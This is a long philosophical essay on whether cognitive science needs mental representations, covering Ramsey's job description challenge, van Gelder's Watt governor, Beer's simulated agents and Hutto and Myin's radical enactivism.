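Sprevak sees the same eliminativist pattern here as in Churchland and Stich, with the job description of a representation in place of folk psychology's description of belief. Unlike them, Ramsey makes an exception for the states that classical theories posit. Stich later objected to drawing conclusions about what exists from a theory of reference. If this objection also applies to Ramsey, he can retreat to the claim that calling receptors representations adds nothing to our explanations, which a neuroscientist could accept without any theory of how the word "representation" refers.

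### Detectors inside models

Sprevak accepts that the firing pin is a serious problem for Dretske's theory, but he denies that edge cells raise the same problem. Neuroscientists usually treat an edge cell as part of a larger model of the scene, in which its activity serves as a surrogate for the edge. They can then explain how an animal deals successfully with edges much as Ramsey explains the success of the family-tree machine. The cell's place in the model makes it a representation, and its covariance with edges might determine what it represents.

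Ramsey's later work leaves room for this kind of combination. In *Untangling two questions about mental representation*, Ramsey (2016) suggests that some theories philosophers had treated as rivals are complementary, because some explain content and others explain function. To apply this combination to a particular edge cell, however, researchers would need evidence that the visual system uses the cell as part of a model, and the cell's response to edges doesn't show that.

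Connectionist networks might also contain models. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez (2009), in *Where is Cognitive Science Heading?*, point to a network that Geoffrey Hinton described in 1986, which learned about relations in a family. Training arranged its patterns of activity so that relations among the patterns matched relations among the family members, and the network could infer relations it had not been trained on. They argue that if the diagram in Ramsey's example is a structural representation, so is this arrangement of patterns.

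Ramsey anticipated this kind of argument and replied that finding similar patterns for similar inputs does not show that the patterns function as representations. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez answer that he looks at patterns one at a time, whereas the network's success depends on the relations among them. They seem right about what a structural representation would have to be, but Ramsey can still demand evidence that later stages of the network use the relations among the patterns. Hinton's network provides some evidence, since its correct answers about unfamiliar relations would otherwise be surprising.

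They give a similar defence of tacit representation, using a proposal by Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie. O'Brien and Opie focus on the group of weights feeding into each hidden unit, which they call a "fan-in", rather than treating all the weights as a single vehicle. Network A has four hidden units, so it would have four fan-ins, and different fan-ins could resemble different aspects of the task. But each fan-in would still contribute to the network's answers about many propositions, so none would be a separate vehicle for *dogs have fur*.

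Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez also argue that classical theories fail Ramsey's test. They imagine cutting a map into squares and rearranging them. The result no longer matches the town in any straightforward way, but a secret agent who knows the code can still use it. They conclude that any map, including an ordinary one, guides someone successfully only because its user knows how to apply it. They trace the idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that a picture doesn't determine its own application. If they are right, the groove in Car B represents the track only for someone who can interpret it, and structural representation violates the ban on inner readers.

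Both arguments would remove Ramsey's contrast between classical and connectionist theories. If networks contain models, more of cognitive science is representational than Ramsey thinks, but if every model needs an interpreter, less of it is. The argument from the rearranged map seems less convincing, because a machine could also use the map if one of its parts put the squares back in order. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez respond that what counts as a normal map depends on people's practice of reading maps. That may be true of paper maps, but they would need a further argument to show that a rat's brain needs anything like this practice.

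### How precise should the job description be?

Rupert doubts that philosophers had neglected the role of representations. He lists Dretske, Millikan, Cummins and several others who had discussed it, and notes that Ramsey acknowledges much of this work. He suspects Ramsey is really bothered that these philosophers left the job description of representations vague. Rupert thinks they were right to leave it vague, because scientists usually revise their concepts as they learn more, instead of requiring new discoveries to fit a detailed definition.

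This is a fair criticism of Ramsey's account of the literature, but it doesn't answer the firing pin objection, because Dretske could have addressed the question of function and still given the wrong answer.

Rupert therefore proposes that a detector is a mental representation if it belongs to a system that produces intelligent behaviour, contributes to that behaviour partly by tracking what the behaviour is directed at, and has this role because of distinctively cognitive processes, such as learning from errors. A firing pin meets none of these conditions, and neither does a rod on Car A, since the car is not a cognitive system. An edge cell, by contrast, contributes to seeing a table, which might lead someone to put a coffee cup on it or use it to barricade a door.

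He gives another example in which a unit in someone's brain tracks an acquaintance, John. It helps the person greet John and hand him something he had asked to borrow. One day the person says "Hi, John" to a stranger named Tom. We can explain the mistake by saying that the unit represents John but Tom activated it. Rupert compares the disjunctive alternative, that the unit represents *John or Tom*, to overfitting in statistics, where a model matches past data too closely and then predicts new data badly.

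Ramsey could object that placing a relay in a sophisticated system doesn't turn it into a representation. Rupert's best response is that cognitive scientists want to explain behaviour described in terms of its relations to outside things, such as greeting John. An explanation that mentioned only the unit's effects on its neighbours would leave out why the behaviour concerned John. This leaves open whether the explanation must say that the unit represents John or only that it tracks him, which is much the same problem as the one about the groove and the track.

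Klein and Clutton, in *What Is the Job of the Job Description Challenge?*, argue that much of the literature interprets Ramsey's question in ways that make its answer trivial. They distinguish "esoteric" semantics, which concerns how a representation relates to the world, from "exoteric" semantics, which concerns the meaning of representations within a computational framework. They think the interesting question is how the two interact, and that researchers can answer it only case by case. Some of the cases they consider meet the challenge. If this reading of the challenge is right, we shouldn't expect a single verdict on connectionism or neuroscience as a whole.

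Ramsey may also have misdescribed how scientists use the word "representation". Akagi notes in *Representation Re-construed* that cognitive scientists don't say that firing pins represent triggers, as they should if they thought every receptor was a representation. He proposes that they apply the term only to receptors in systems they see as organisms. To see something as an organism, in his sense, is to attribute goals and behaviour to it and to believe that it has mechanisms that produce the behaviour.

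Frogs easily qualify, but guns don't. The goals we attribute to frogs also favour saying that a cell represents *fly* rather than *fly or pellet*, since only the fly is useful to the frog. Akagi's borderline case is Herbert, a robot that wandered around an MIT laboratory collecting soda cans. People are about as willing to say that Herbert represents the cans as they are to take its goals seriously.

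This explains why scientists don't accept Ramsey's more absurd examples, but it doesn't show that they are right to call edge cells representations. Akagi says explicitly that his account concerns when scientists ascribe representations, not which states really are representations. Ramsey could accept the account as a description of scientific practice and still object to that practice.

### States that tell a system what to do

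Almost all the examples so far have been states that supposedly represent how things are. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, considers states that shape what a system does. Everyday directive representations include furniture assembly instructions and the footprints on the floor of an airport body scanner, which show travellers where to stand. Neuroscientists also describe motor commands as having directive content.

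Ward thinks directive states need a job description too, because otherwise anything that reliably causes a behaviour would count as an instruction. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, it makes a muscle contract. Ward calls such a state a trigger and denies that it represents the command "contract". Triggers are reliably connected to outputs, as receptors are to inputs, though Ward takes no position on whether Ramsey is right about receptors.

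Ward proposes that a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific contribution to an outcome and could bring that outcome about through different behaviours. A state in the premotor cortex, for instance, may cause a monkey to grasp an object with different fingers or movements, depending on the object's shape and where the hand starts. Saying that the state represents grasping helps explain how the monkey succeeds in these conditions. She argues that if the state always produced the same movement, an ordinary causal explanation would be enough.

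The contribution must be specific because many states help with an outcome without being directed at it. Parts of the cerebellum keep a person balanced during a throw, but this doesn't mean they represent throwing. Roughly, small changes in a directive representation should produce correspondingly small changes in the outcome.

Ward's condition depends on what a particular state inside the system can do, so flexible behavior is not enough to meet it. A bacterium may whip its tail to escape danger on one occasion and to reach food on another. Ward argues that this use of the same movement for different purposes is no evidence about whether the bacterium has internal states that represent those purposes.

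Researchers can test this condition by keeping the state the same, changing the circumstances, and seeing whether the behaviour changes while the outcome stays constant. The condition also excludes many of the motor states to which neuroscientists ascribe content. But it may be too easy to meet. A mammal keeps its body near a set temperature by shivering in the cold and sweating or panting in the heat, and a slightly higher set point leads to a slightly higher body temperature. If some state in the brain fixes that set point, it seems to count as a directive representation on Ward's account. Someone who thinks that shivering and sweating need only a causal explanation would have to require more than flexibility.

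## Dynamical systems theory and the Watt governor

Eighteenth-century engineers needed steam engines to run at a steady speed even when the load or the steam pressure changed. James Watt solved the problem by adapting the centrifugal governor from windmills. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that cognition might not be computation over representations. He thought "representation" was too crude a concept for a process in which two things continuously shape each other, which is a different objection from Ramsey's complaint that receptors only pass effects along.

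### How the governor works

The engine turns a heavy flywheel, which turns a vertical spindle. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball at the end. As the spindle speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the engine's steam valve, which slows the engine. If the engine slows too much, perhaps because someone has connected another machine to it, the arms drop and the valve opens.

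Van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary computational one. It would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate how much the pressure should change, work out how far to move the valve, and move it. Then it would start again. Such a device contains a symbol for the engine's speed and works in separate steps, with a part for each subtask. Van Gelder thought that these features usually come together, and that Watt's governor has none of them.

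We can describe Watt's governor with two equations, which Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, take from the engineering literature. The equation for the arms is:

ψ″ = (nω)² sin ψ cos ψ − (g/l) sin ψ − (b/m) ψ′

Here ψ is the angle between an arm and the spindle, ψ′ is the rate at which the angle changes, and ψ″ is the rate at which ψ′ changes. The flywheel turns at speed ω and the spindle at speed nω, where n is the gear ratio. Gravitational acceleration is g, the length of an arm is l, the mass of a ball is m, and friction is b. The first term on the right describes the spinning, which raises the arms. The second describes gravity, which lowers them, and the third describes friction, which resists movement in either direction.

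The equation for the flywheel is:

Iω′ = k cos ψ − G

I is the moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to change the flywheel's speed, and ω′ is the rate at which that speed changes. G is the load, and k is a constant that relates the height of the balls to the engine's turning force. When the arms hang low, cos ψ is large, so the engine gets more steam and its turning force increases.

The speed ω appears in the equation for the arms, and the angle ψ appears in the equation for the flywheel. Dynamicists call this coupling. The arms and the flywheel affect each other at every moment, so one can't work out how either will move without knowing what the other is doing.

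Both quantities remain constant when cos ψ = G/k and (nω)² = g/(l cos ψ). The steady speed is therefore lower under a heavier load. In this simplified model, a 10% increase in load reduces the speed by about 5%, so the governor keeps the speed only roughly constant.

### From steam engines to minds

Dynamical systems theory is the mathematics of systems that change over time. It treats each possible state of a system as a point in a space, and the system's behaviour as a path through that space. Some paths lead to an attractor, a state or cycle of states that the system settles into. With suitable parameters, the governor's steady speed and arm angle form an attractor.

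Van Gelder proposed that cognitive systems may be dynamical systems of this kind, and that we may understand them better by using such equations than by treating them as computers. He meant the governor to play the role for dynamicists that the digital computer played for their opponents, though he didn't think that a governor has a mind.

Some of the evidence came from studies of movement. If you wag your two index fingers slowly, you can easily move them either in step or in opposition. As you speed up, the second pattern becomes unstable, and eventually your fingers fall into step. When you slow down again, the second pattern becomes possible only at a speed somewhat below the one at which it collapsed. Scott Kelso and colleagues described all of this with a single equation for the fingers' relative timing, and nothing in the equation corresponds to an instruction to either finger.

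A dynamical system can still have representations. In a passage Bechtel quotes in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, van Gelder and Robert Port allowed that states, attractors and paths could all represent things, but said that the laws governing a dynamical system apply to its numerical states rather than to representations as such.

In *Representation in Dynamical Systems*, Hutson (2021) describes an example from research on smell. Skarda and Freeman recorded electrical activity in rabbits' olfactory bulbs. They found chaotic activity before an odour arrived, and proposed that each odour a rabbit had learned to recognise then drew the activity into its own repeating cycle. Learning a new odour slightly shifted the existing cycles. Hutson considers such a cycle a representation of the odour, although it looks nothing like a symbol.

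### Does the arm angle represent the engine's speed?

Van Gelder accepted that a representation is a state that stands in for something and thereby enables a system to deal with it appropriately. He thought the arm angle only seems to fit this description. His test was whether it helps to describe the governor in representational terms, and he pointed out that the standard explanations of how governors work contain no reference to representations.

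Bechtel replies that an explanation can rely on a stand-in without calling it that. The flywheel's speed can't move the valve by itself, so Watt added a mechanism that turns the speed into an arm angle, which a linkage can use to move the valve. Someone who didn't understand the governor would need to learn this first. On Bechtel's account, a representation involves what is represented, the state that represents it, and a user that relies on that state. In the governor, these are the engine's speed, the arm angle and the valve. He therefore agrees with van Gelder that a correlation between angle and speed isn't enough to make the angle a representation, but thinks the valve's use of the angle supplies what is missing.

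Van Gelder also denied that the arms' angle and the engine's speed are properly correlated, because the arms take time to move. If the engine suddenly speeds up, the arms briefly hang too low for the new speed. Bechtel answered that representations can be inaccurate, and that anyone who thinks effects can represent their causes should expect some delay.

This reply assumes that the angle represents the engine's speed at that moment. If it represents the speed a fraction of a second earlier, it may be accurate. The governor would work the same way in either case. The steady-state equations raise a similar problem, because they link the angle to the load as well as to the speed. Bechtel could argue that the angle represents speed, because the load affects the arms only by changing the speed. But a theorist who thinks the governor's job is to match the steam supply to the load could argue that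 the angle represents load. The valve's use of the angle therefore doesn't obviously give the angle a determinate content.

Van Gelder's main argument was that because the arm angle and engine speed are coupled, each continuously determining the other, representation is "just the wrong sort of conceptual tool to apply". This doesn't seem right. When a driver watches the speedometer and adjusts the accelerator, the car's speed moves the needle and the needle's position affects the speed through the driver, yet the needle still represents the speed. As Bechtel says, one thing can stand in for another while helping to change it.

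### The price of saying yes

A harder objection to answer is that Bechtel's standard for representation is too easy to meet. Anthony Chemero asks what the notion of representation contributes once we have the equations, which already predict how the arms and the flywheel will move. Calling the angle of the arms a representation doesn't improve the predictions. The firing pin in Ramsey's example also has a user, since the gun needs it to pass on the movement of the trigger.

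Hutson suggests that people resist Bechtel's view because the arms push the valve rather than informing it of anything. He proposes that a part is a representation if we can separate the information it carries from its physical form. For example, an engineer could replace the arms with an electronic sensor and a motor and still control the valve. But an engineer could also replace a firing pin with an electrical circuit, so this criterion seems to count the relays as representations again.

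The dispute depends on which sense of "representation" is meant. In the thin sense, the arm angle represents the engine's speed because one can calculate a steady speed from the angle. In the thick sense, the angle must also stand in for the speed and be capable of misrepresenting it. Suppose rust stiffens the hinges, so the arms stay low while the engine races. Bechtel can say that the governor has registered the wrong speed. Chemero can say that the arms are stuck and the valve is open, and that this fully explains why the engine is racing.

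Bechtel's description adds a standard by which the arms can be in the wrong place. But that standard seems to come from Watt and his customers, who wanted the engine to run steadily. Bechtel would need natural selection or learning, rather than a designer, to supply a similar standard for an animal's inner states. He discusses theories of that kind, but the example of the governor can't show that they work.

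*When does a control system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2026) gives a more ambitious answer to van Gelder, arguing that every control system, including a governor, computes and represents. In their theory, a physical process computes when someone or something uses it to get the result of an abstract calculation. They think the governor's controlling mechanism calculates the difference between the engine's actual and desired speeds. In their view, this explains the design of Watt's linkages and lets us put mechanical governors, digital thermostats and people adjusting a car heater in one class.

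This establishes less than it seems to about content. Their basic representation relation runs from physical things to abstract descriptions of them, so a number represents the position of a part of the governor. This is different from the part's position representing the speed of the engine. They say that the engine "owns" the computation only as a proxy for the engineer who designed it. They also grant that we can understand what the governor does as a whole without describing any information processing, which is much of what van Gelder wanted.

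Baltieri and colleagues show how easy it can be to find a representational description. They use active inference, a theory in which perception and action both reduce prediction errors. They write down a model that the governor might have of its engine, with hidden causes, noisy observations and an expected arm angle. With some further assumptions, they recover the usual equation for how the engine's speed changes near its steady state. So one can describe the governor as an agent that predicts the angle of its own arms and acts to make the prediction true.

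They don't conclude that the governor contains such a model. The uncertainties in the model are those of the scientist who wrote it, not properties of the governor. The result is a good reason not to infer that a system has an inner model from the fact that it behaves as if it had one. It is less of a problem for Bechtel, who points to a particular part and the mechanism that uses it.

### Things that are absent or abstract

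Even if van Gelder is right about the governor, it may be a poor guide to minds. The governor can use "the world as its own model", as the roboticist Rodney Brooks recommended, because the engine is always there, acting on its arms. A person planning tomorrow's journey, however, has to take account of a train that hasn't arrived yet.

Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, argued that the sceptics had claimed more than their evidence supported. Clark and Toribio are best known for identifying "representation-hungry" problems, which require an agent to deal with something absent or abstract. In the abstract cases, the relevant things are present but share no simple physical property. Valuable objects, for instance, include coins, paintings and old stamps, so a person can't pick them out by responding to one shape or colour. Clark and Toribio thought that such problems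 call for inner states that regroup sensory input. They also preferred to treat representation as a matter of degree and type, so the governor could be a marginal case.

Opponents of representation have answered in two ways. One is to try to explain the representation-hungry cases dynamically. Chemero distrusts arguments that rule out a research programme before anyone has pursued it very far, and some researchers have done the kind of work he favours. In 2002 Iris van Rooij and colleagues asked people whether they could move a distant object with rods of various lengths. This required the participants to consider an action they weren't performing. Their answers depended partly on the order in which they saw the rods, and the researchers modelled this as movement between two attractors, one for "yes" and one for "no". The model helps to explain when people change their answers, but it takes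 for granted the influence of the rod's length, which is what a representationalist would most want to explain.

Degenaar and Myin (2014), in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, reject the assumption behind the challenge. They argue that whether thinking about absent or abstract things requires representations depends on whether more basic cognition requires them, so representation-hungry cases can't settle the dispute. Their argument has some merit. If I respond today to something that happened yesterday, that event must have left some trace in me, but a scar is also a trace and doesn't represent the injury. Still, cases involving absent things rule out one alternative explanation, that the agent relies on continuous contact with the thing.

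*Embodied cognition as analog computation* (2018) also argues that intuitions about simple systems such as the governor have had too much influence. It recommends considering the MONIAC, a computer in which flowing water models an economy. The water changes continuously, as the governor does, but the machine's purpose is to represent amounts of money with water levels and flows, although economists decided what those levels and flows stand for.

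### Beer's agents

Randall Beer has studied these questions with simulated agents that are simple enough to analyse in detail. In a 2003 study, an agent moved left and right while a circle or a diamond fell towards it. Its task was to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It had seven sensors, each of which detected the distance to an object along a different line of sight, and a network of 14 artificial neurons, some of which fed back into one another. Beer used an evolutionary algorithm to set the connections, repeatedly keeping and varying the networks that performed best.

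The successful agent that Beer analysed first moved under the object, then scanned it by moving from side to side, and finally either stayed beneath it or moved away. He described the agent and its surroundings as one coupled system. In his account, the agent came to distinguish circles from diamonds gradually, through both its movements and its network's activity, instead of first labelling the object and then acting on the label.

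Beer and Paul Williams later analysed an agent with a harder task. It encountered two circles, one after the other, and had to catch or avoid the second depending on how its size compared with the first. The first circle had gone by the time the agent had to choose, so this is a small example of dealing with something absent. In a 2015 paper, they used information theory to trace how information about the sizes moved through the agent and came together in its decision. They also used dynamical systems theory to study how the first circle changed the agent's state, and how this affected its path when the second circle appeared.

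The equations describe how the agent's state changes on each trial, while the information measures summarise how its states vary with the sizes over many trials, so the two analyses are not rival predictions of its behaviour. Baltieri and colleagues cite the 2015 paper as an example of treating the two approaches as complementary. Zednik (2011) similarly argues that some dynamical explanations describe mechanisms, so it may be possible to look for representations among the parts of those mechanisms.

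But information in this sense is only covariance, and any agent that succeeds at the second task must carry some information about the first circle, in its network or perhaps in the position of its body. A better way to test whether the agent uses that information would be to change the state that carries it. If researchers put the agent in the state that a larger first circle would have produced, and the agent then treated the second circle as the smaller one, that would be good evidence that the state was acting as a stand-in. Chemero could still reply that the equations predict the same result.

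Machine-learning researchers have also applied the dynamical approach to trained networks. In 2019 Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied recurrent networks, whose activity at each step depends partly on their activity at the previous one. They trained the networks to classify reviews as positive or negative, and found that the networks' states moved roughly along a line of stable points. Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions, and its final position determined the classification. The researchers called this both a line attractor and a low-dimensional representation.

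A network like this keeps a trace of words it is no longer receiving, and later processing depends on that trace, so it is a better candidate for representing something than the governor is. Training also changed the network's connections when its verdicts were wrong, which provides a standard of success that doesn't depend on how someone later describes its states. But that standard applies most directly to the verdict, and it doesn't settle whether a position on the line, halfway through a review, represents the reviewer's opinion or only the balance of positive and negative words so far.

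## Radical enactivism: basic minds without content

Training gives a network a standard it can fail to meet, and natural selection does something similar for animals. Frogs snap at things because snapping fed their ancestors, so a frog that snaps at a pellet and gets no food has failed by that standard. Hutto and Myin accept that an animal's responses can fail in this sense, but they deny that the frog has got anything wrong about the world.

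Enactivists hold that cognition consists in an organism's active dealings with its surroundings. Hutto and Myin defend a radical version of this view in two books, *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) and *Evolving Enactivism* (2017). As Roberts explains in a review of the first book, they think that more moderate enactivists still rely on representation, and that only creatures with a public language need it.

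### Directedness without accuracy

Radical enactivists hold that basic cognition has no content, and so no accuracy conditions. Thompson (2018), in a review of *Evolving Enactivism*, explains that "basic" covers all cognition that doesn't involve public language or other cultural symbols. The thesis therefore applies to much of adult human life as well as to frogs. Seeing a cup and reaching for it are basic, and so are some forms of imagining and remembering.

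Basic cognition is still about things. Hutto and Myin, in *Evolving Enactivism*, call this directedness "Ur-intentionality", and say that it targets things without specifying them in a way that could be true or false. One of their examples is the female cricket, which finds a male by walking towards his song. Her auditory system is matched to the tone and rhythm of her own species' song, so her walking targets males of that species. If she walks towards a loudspeaker playing that song, she won't find a mate, but on this view she hasn't misrepresented the loudspeaker as a male.

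Hutto and Myin don't reject content altogether. They accept that the sentence "it is raining" can be true or false, and that the thoughts of people who have mastered a language can be too. They think this kind of content arises with shared social practices.

### The hard problem

Their main argument against content in basic minds is what they call the hard problem of content. Salis (2022), in *The given and the hard problem of content*, reconstructs it from their first book. It goes roughly as follows:

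1. Naturalists may explain content only by appealing to things that are scientifically respectable.
2. Information, understood as covariance, is respectable.
3. States with content have semantic properties, such as truth, reference and entailment.
4. Covariance does not supply these properties. The number of rings in a tree trunk covaries with the tree's age, but the rings don't say how old the tree is.
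5. So a theory that explains content only by information has no naturalistic source for semantic properties. If it treats information as contentful from the start, it assumes what it should explain.

A naturalist could respond that content is a natural property but doesn't reduce to covariance. Hutto and Myin see no good reason to expect science to support this view, and prefer to deny that basic minds have content.

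Hardly anyone in the debate rejects the fourth step. In *The Hard Problem of Content*, Miłkowski (2015) even adds the argument that covariance, like resemblance, is symmetric, while representation need not be. The disagreement is over whether naturalists have anything to add to covariance, and the obvious candidate is function.

### Why function isn't enough for them

Hutto and Myin consider teleosemantics the best naturalistic theory of content available. They agree that selection can explain what a frog's response targets and why missing the target is a failure. They keep this part of the theory, drop the claim that selection explains content, and call the result "teleosemiotics".

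Hutto and Myin deny that the frog's state has content partly because that content would be indeterminate. They borrow Fodor's argument that natural selection depends on how many flies a frog eats, not on the description under which it eats them. They think content must present its object in a particular way, for instance as a fly or as a small dark thing, and selection doesn't settle which. Some philosophers of biology reply that the descriptions are compatible, so the state's content could include all of them.

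Hutto and Myin answer that even if we can assign a content to the state, we don't need one to explain the frog's behaviour. States of this type corresponded well enough to the presence of flies that frogs which snapped in response got fed. Hutto and Myin also hold that a biological norm isn't a norm of truth. A heart that stops pumping malfunctions, but it doesn't misrepresent anything.

The argument about descriptions sets a requirement beyond accuracy. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, distinguish the requirement that a state can be true or false from the requirement that it represents its object under a particular guise. Someone may think of one man both as the mayor and as her neighbour without realising that the mayor is her neighbour. Philosophers often say that she represents him under two guises, but Millikan offers an explanation without guises.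 Mann and Pain conclude that teleosemantics has to meet only the first requirement.

They think it does so, and give the honeybee's waggle dance as an example. Like the beaver's tail slap, the dance prompts others to act, in this case to fly off and look for food. It guides them successfully by corresponding to the food's location under a certain mapping. This mapping depends on the function of the bees that respond to the dance, so it isn't just a correlation between dances and food, and a dance that maps to an empty field is wrong.

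The example also helps to answer the comparison with the heart. A bee might follow a correct dance and be eaten by a bird on the way, or follow an incorrect one and happen upon other flowers. The dance's correctness is therefore separate from the trip's success, much as a true belief can lead to a bad outcome. The heart's case has no similar distinction. Hutto and Myin could still say that the match between dance and location explains everything, and that calling it truth adds nothing. But then they would be objecting that content is unnecessary, which is a weaker claim than that naturalists can't account for it.

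### What brains do instead

To explain what brains do if they don't process representations, Hutto and Myin draw on a 2012 paper by Rosa Cao, who asked whether parts of the brain send each other signals with content. She considered possible signals, including electrical impulses and neurotransmitters, and possible receivers, from single cells to large assemblies.

Cao found that these receivers could get "vanishingly little" content. At most, the message reaching a neuron would be something like "I'm active!" She compared the neuron to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following rules for manipulating symbols. The neuron responds to local conditions, and evolution has coordinated those responses with things outside that matter to the organism.

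Hutto and Myin extend this description of the single neuron to all neural activity. In their view, the brain influences an organism's responses by keeping the organism connected to particular features of the world. For example, activity in a frog's visual system helps the frog respond to flies, but it doesn't carry a message to any other part of the brain that a fly is there.

Cao's paper supports only part of this. She thought areas of the brain might use a minimal kind of semantic information, and that whole organisms, which are flexible and able to act, use a richer kind. Hutto and Myin reject even the minimal kind, and deny that an organism without language has states with content. They need their arguments against teleosemantics to get from her conclusion to theirs.

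They also object to saying that the brain stores or transmits information, even when "information" means only covariance. They cite Christopher Timpson, who warns in his work on quantum teleportation against treating information as something one could move around like potatoes or butter. They prefer to say that brains are sensitive to information. The warning about this metaphor is useful, but it doesn't show that no state inside the brain stands in for something else.

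The neuroscientist Eric Thomson challenged them on this with the example of songbirds, in the comments on their Brains Blog post about Ur-intentionality. A young songbird listens to an adult's song and may then go months without singing. When it starts, it sings badly and gradually comes to match the adult. If it is deaf by then, it never learns the song. Some of its neurons start responding to the adult's song before the bird can sing. Thomson concludes that the bird stores a representation of the song and corrects its own singing by comparing the two.

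Myin replied that hearing the adult changes the young bird's brain in a way that affects its later learning. The correspondence between the changed brain and the song explains the bird's success, so he saw no need to add content or stored information to the explanation.

The bird's corrections introduce a standard for its singing, but not for the stored pattern. If the pattern differs slightly from the adult's song, the bird may learn to match the pattern perfectly and still sing the wrong song. To say that the pattern misrepresents the adult's song, Thomson also has to say that the pattern's function is to match that song. This is plausible, and he agrees that representation requires function as well as covariance. Myin can accept that the pattern has this function and still deny that it is inaccurate, so the case leads back to the dispute over teleosemantics.

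### Had naturalists already solved the problem?

Miłkowski argues that Hutto and Myin are attacking a theory that hardly anyone holds, because even decades ago Dretske, Millikan and Fodor didn't rely on covariance alone. Others appeal to structural similarity or to how a state controls behaviour, though Miłkowski doesn't think either is enough by itself.

His main example is Dretske's 1986 definition of functional meaning. On this definition, *d*'s being *G* means that *w* is *F* if *d* has the function of indicating the condition of *w*, and performs this function partly by indicating, through being *G*, that *w* is *F*.

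For a fuel gauge, *d* is the gauge, *w* is the tank, *G* is the needle's pointing to "full", and *F* is the tank's being full. If the needle jams at "full" while the tank empties, the gauge no longer indicates how much fuel there is. Indicating the fuel level is still its function, though, so it misrepresents the tank as full. As with the governor, a designer supplied the function, and an animal's inner states would need to get theirs from another source. Miłkowski concludes that indication and function together provide accuracy conditions without requiring anything a naturalist should reject.

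Miłkowski admits that Dretske's theory has other problems, such as an imprecise account of function, and claims only that it solves the hard problem in principle. Salis says that Hutto and Myin's reply to Miłkowski in their second book consists mostly of arguments against teleosemantics. They can reasonably say that Miłkowski hasn't shown that a functional norm is a norm of truth. But then the hard problem, as an argument about covariance, doesn't refute the theories they most need to refute.

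Miłkowski's second objection is that Hutto and Myin hold mental and linguistic representation to different standards. They say that sentences have content, but nobody has a complete naturalistic theory of truth for natural languages. Alfred Tarski defined truth for formal languages and insisted that his definition didn't work for natural ones. We can still say when a simple English sentence is true, and vision scientists can say when many simple visual states are accurate. Miłkowski argues that if this partial understanding is enough to attribute content to sentences, it should be enough for visual states too. If it isn't enough for either, then no claim is true or false, including the claims of radical enactivism.

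Other critics similarly charge that the hard problem is a "universal acid" that would dissolve Hutto and Myin's own account too. Hutto and Myin reply that a problem that is impossible to solve with one set of resources can be soluble with another. Their account can draw on anthropology, developmental and comparative psychology, and social neuroscience. They defend this by adopting a "relaxed" naturalism, on which philosophy and science constrain each other but neither has to reduce to the other.

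This answers the charge of inconsistency but makes it harder to insist on a strict reduction of perceptual content. If a relaxed naturalist may explain sentences in terms of social norms without reducing those norms to physics, a vision scientist may ask for the same freedom to explain perception in terms of accuracy. Salis similarly points out that Hutto and Myin's own naturalism excludes only mysterious entities and processes. Neither biological functions nor social norms seem mysterious.

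### Learning, recognition and illusion

Matthen, in *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism*, doubts that interaction can explain directedness. If you wrestle with someone who happens to be the tallest man in Regina, Saskatchewan, you are wrestling with the tallest man in Regina whether you know it or not. Matthen asks how cognition differs from this, or from the sun's warming someone's hair. Teleosemiotics at least partly answers this, since the frog's response has a function and the warming of hair doesn't. But wrestling can serve a biological function too, so function alone may not explain why seeing an opponent is cognition and gripping him isn't.

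Matthen's other objections concern learning and communication within the brain. A dog that expects food at five o'clock may sit by its bowl, whine, slobber and bother its owner if the food doesn't come. Matthen thinks one learned association controls all these behaviours, and finds it implausible that the dog would acquire separate wiring for each. He also cites research showing that when people get a poor visual signal about an object's shape, touch has more influence on what they perceive. He thinks this requires the brain to represent how reliable each sense is.

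Hutto and Myin could redescribe reliability as how strongly a signal covaries with the object's shape. The dog example is harder for them, because one lasting state seems to affect many behaviours in a way that makes sense only in relation to dinner. Still, a state can last and affect many behaviours without being true or false, so Matthen also needs to explain what gives the dog's state content.

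Matthen gives the example of Sally, who believes that *p*, and that if *p* then *q*. Each belief could covary perfectly with the fact it is about without giving her any tendency to conclude that *q*. According to Matthen, states have content when they belong to a system that treats them according to the logic of the information they carry. He thinks the face-recognition system does something similar when it responds to circles, lines and an oval only if they are arranged as a face.

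If this is right, Hutto and Myin are wrong to infer that content requires a richer kind of information than covariance. The information could be ordinary covariance, and the rest of what content requires could come from how the system is organised. This seems to me Matthen's best objection, though "respecting the logic" of a state needs careful definition. An alarm that sounds only when two detectors are active could be said to respect the logic of "and", but it isn't obvious that its states have content.

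Perceptual illusions pose a different problem for radical enactivism. A straight stick half under water looks bent, and the usual explanation is that vision misrepresents its shape. Roberts points out that if perception has no accuracy conditions, it is hard to say what distinguishes an illusion from seeing correctly. Hutto and Myin say that things can look a certain way to a creature without the creature representing them that way. They could say the error lies in a person's judgement that the stick is bent. But the stick still looks bent to someone who knows about refraction and correctly judges that it is straight.

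Neumann (2023), in *The Hard Problem of Content and Why We Should Solve It*, accepts that we don't pick up ready-made content from the environment. She proposes that the brain produces content by sorting its input into categories, which she argues requires representing the input *as* something. She thinks we should solve the problem rather than do without content because people can change their goals and learn from mistakes, which she thinks contentless creatures couldn't do. The can-collecting robot Herbert, for example, couldn't start collecting glass bottles unless someone reprogrammed it.

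Some of Neumann's evidence comes from infants who can't yet speak. Rachel Barr and colleagues studied infants aged 6, 12 and 18 months, who tend to look longer at a new picture than at a familiar one. The two younger groups showed this preference only when tested immediately, while the oldest still showed it after a day but not after a week. The preference lasted longer when the researchers paired the pictures with a more memorable event, in which an experimenter took a mitten off a puppet. After some changes to the procedure, they found it after a day in the younger infants and after a week in the oldest. Neumann infers that infants store experiences according to how those experiences are related, and therefore store them as something.

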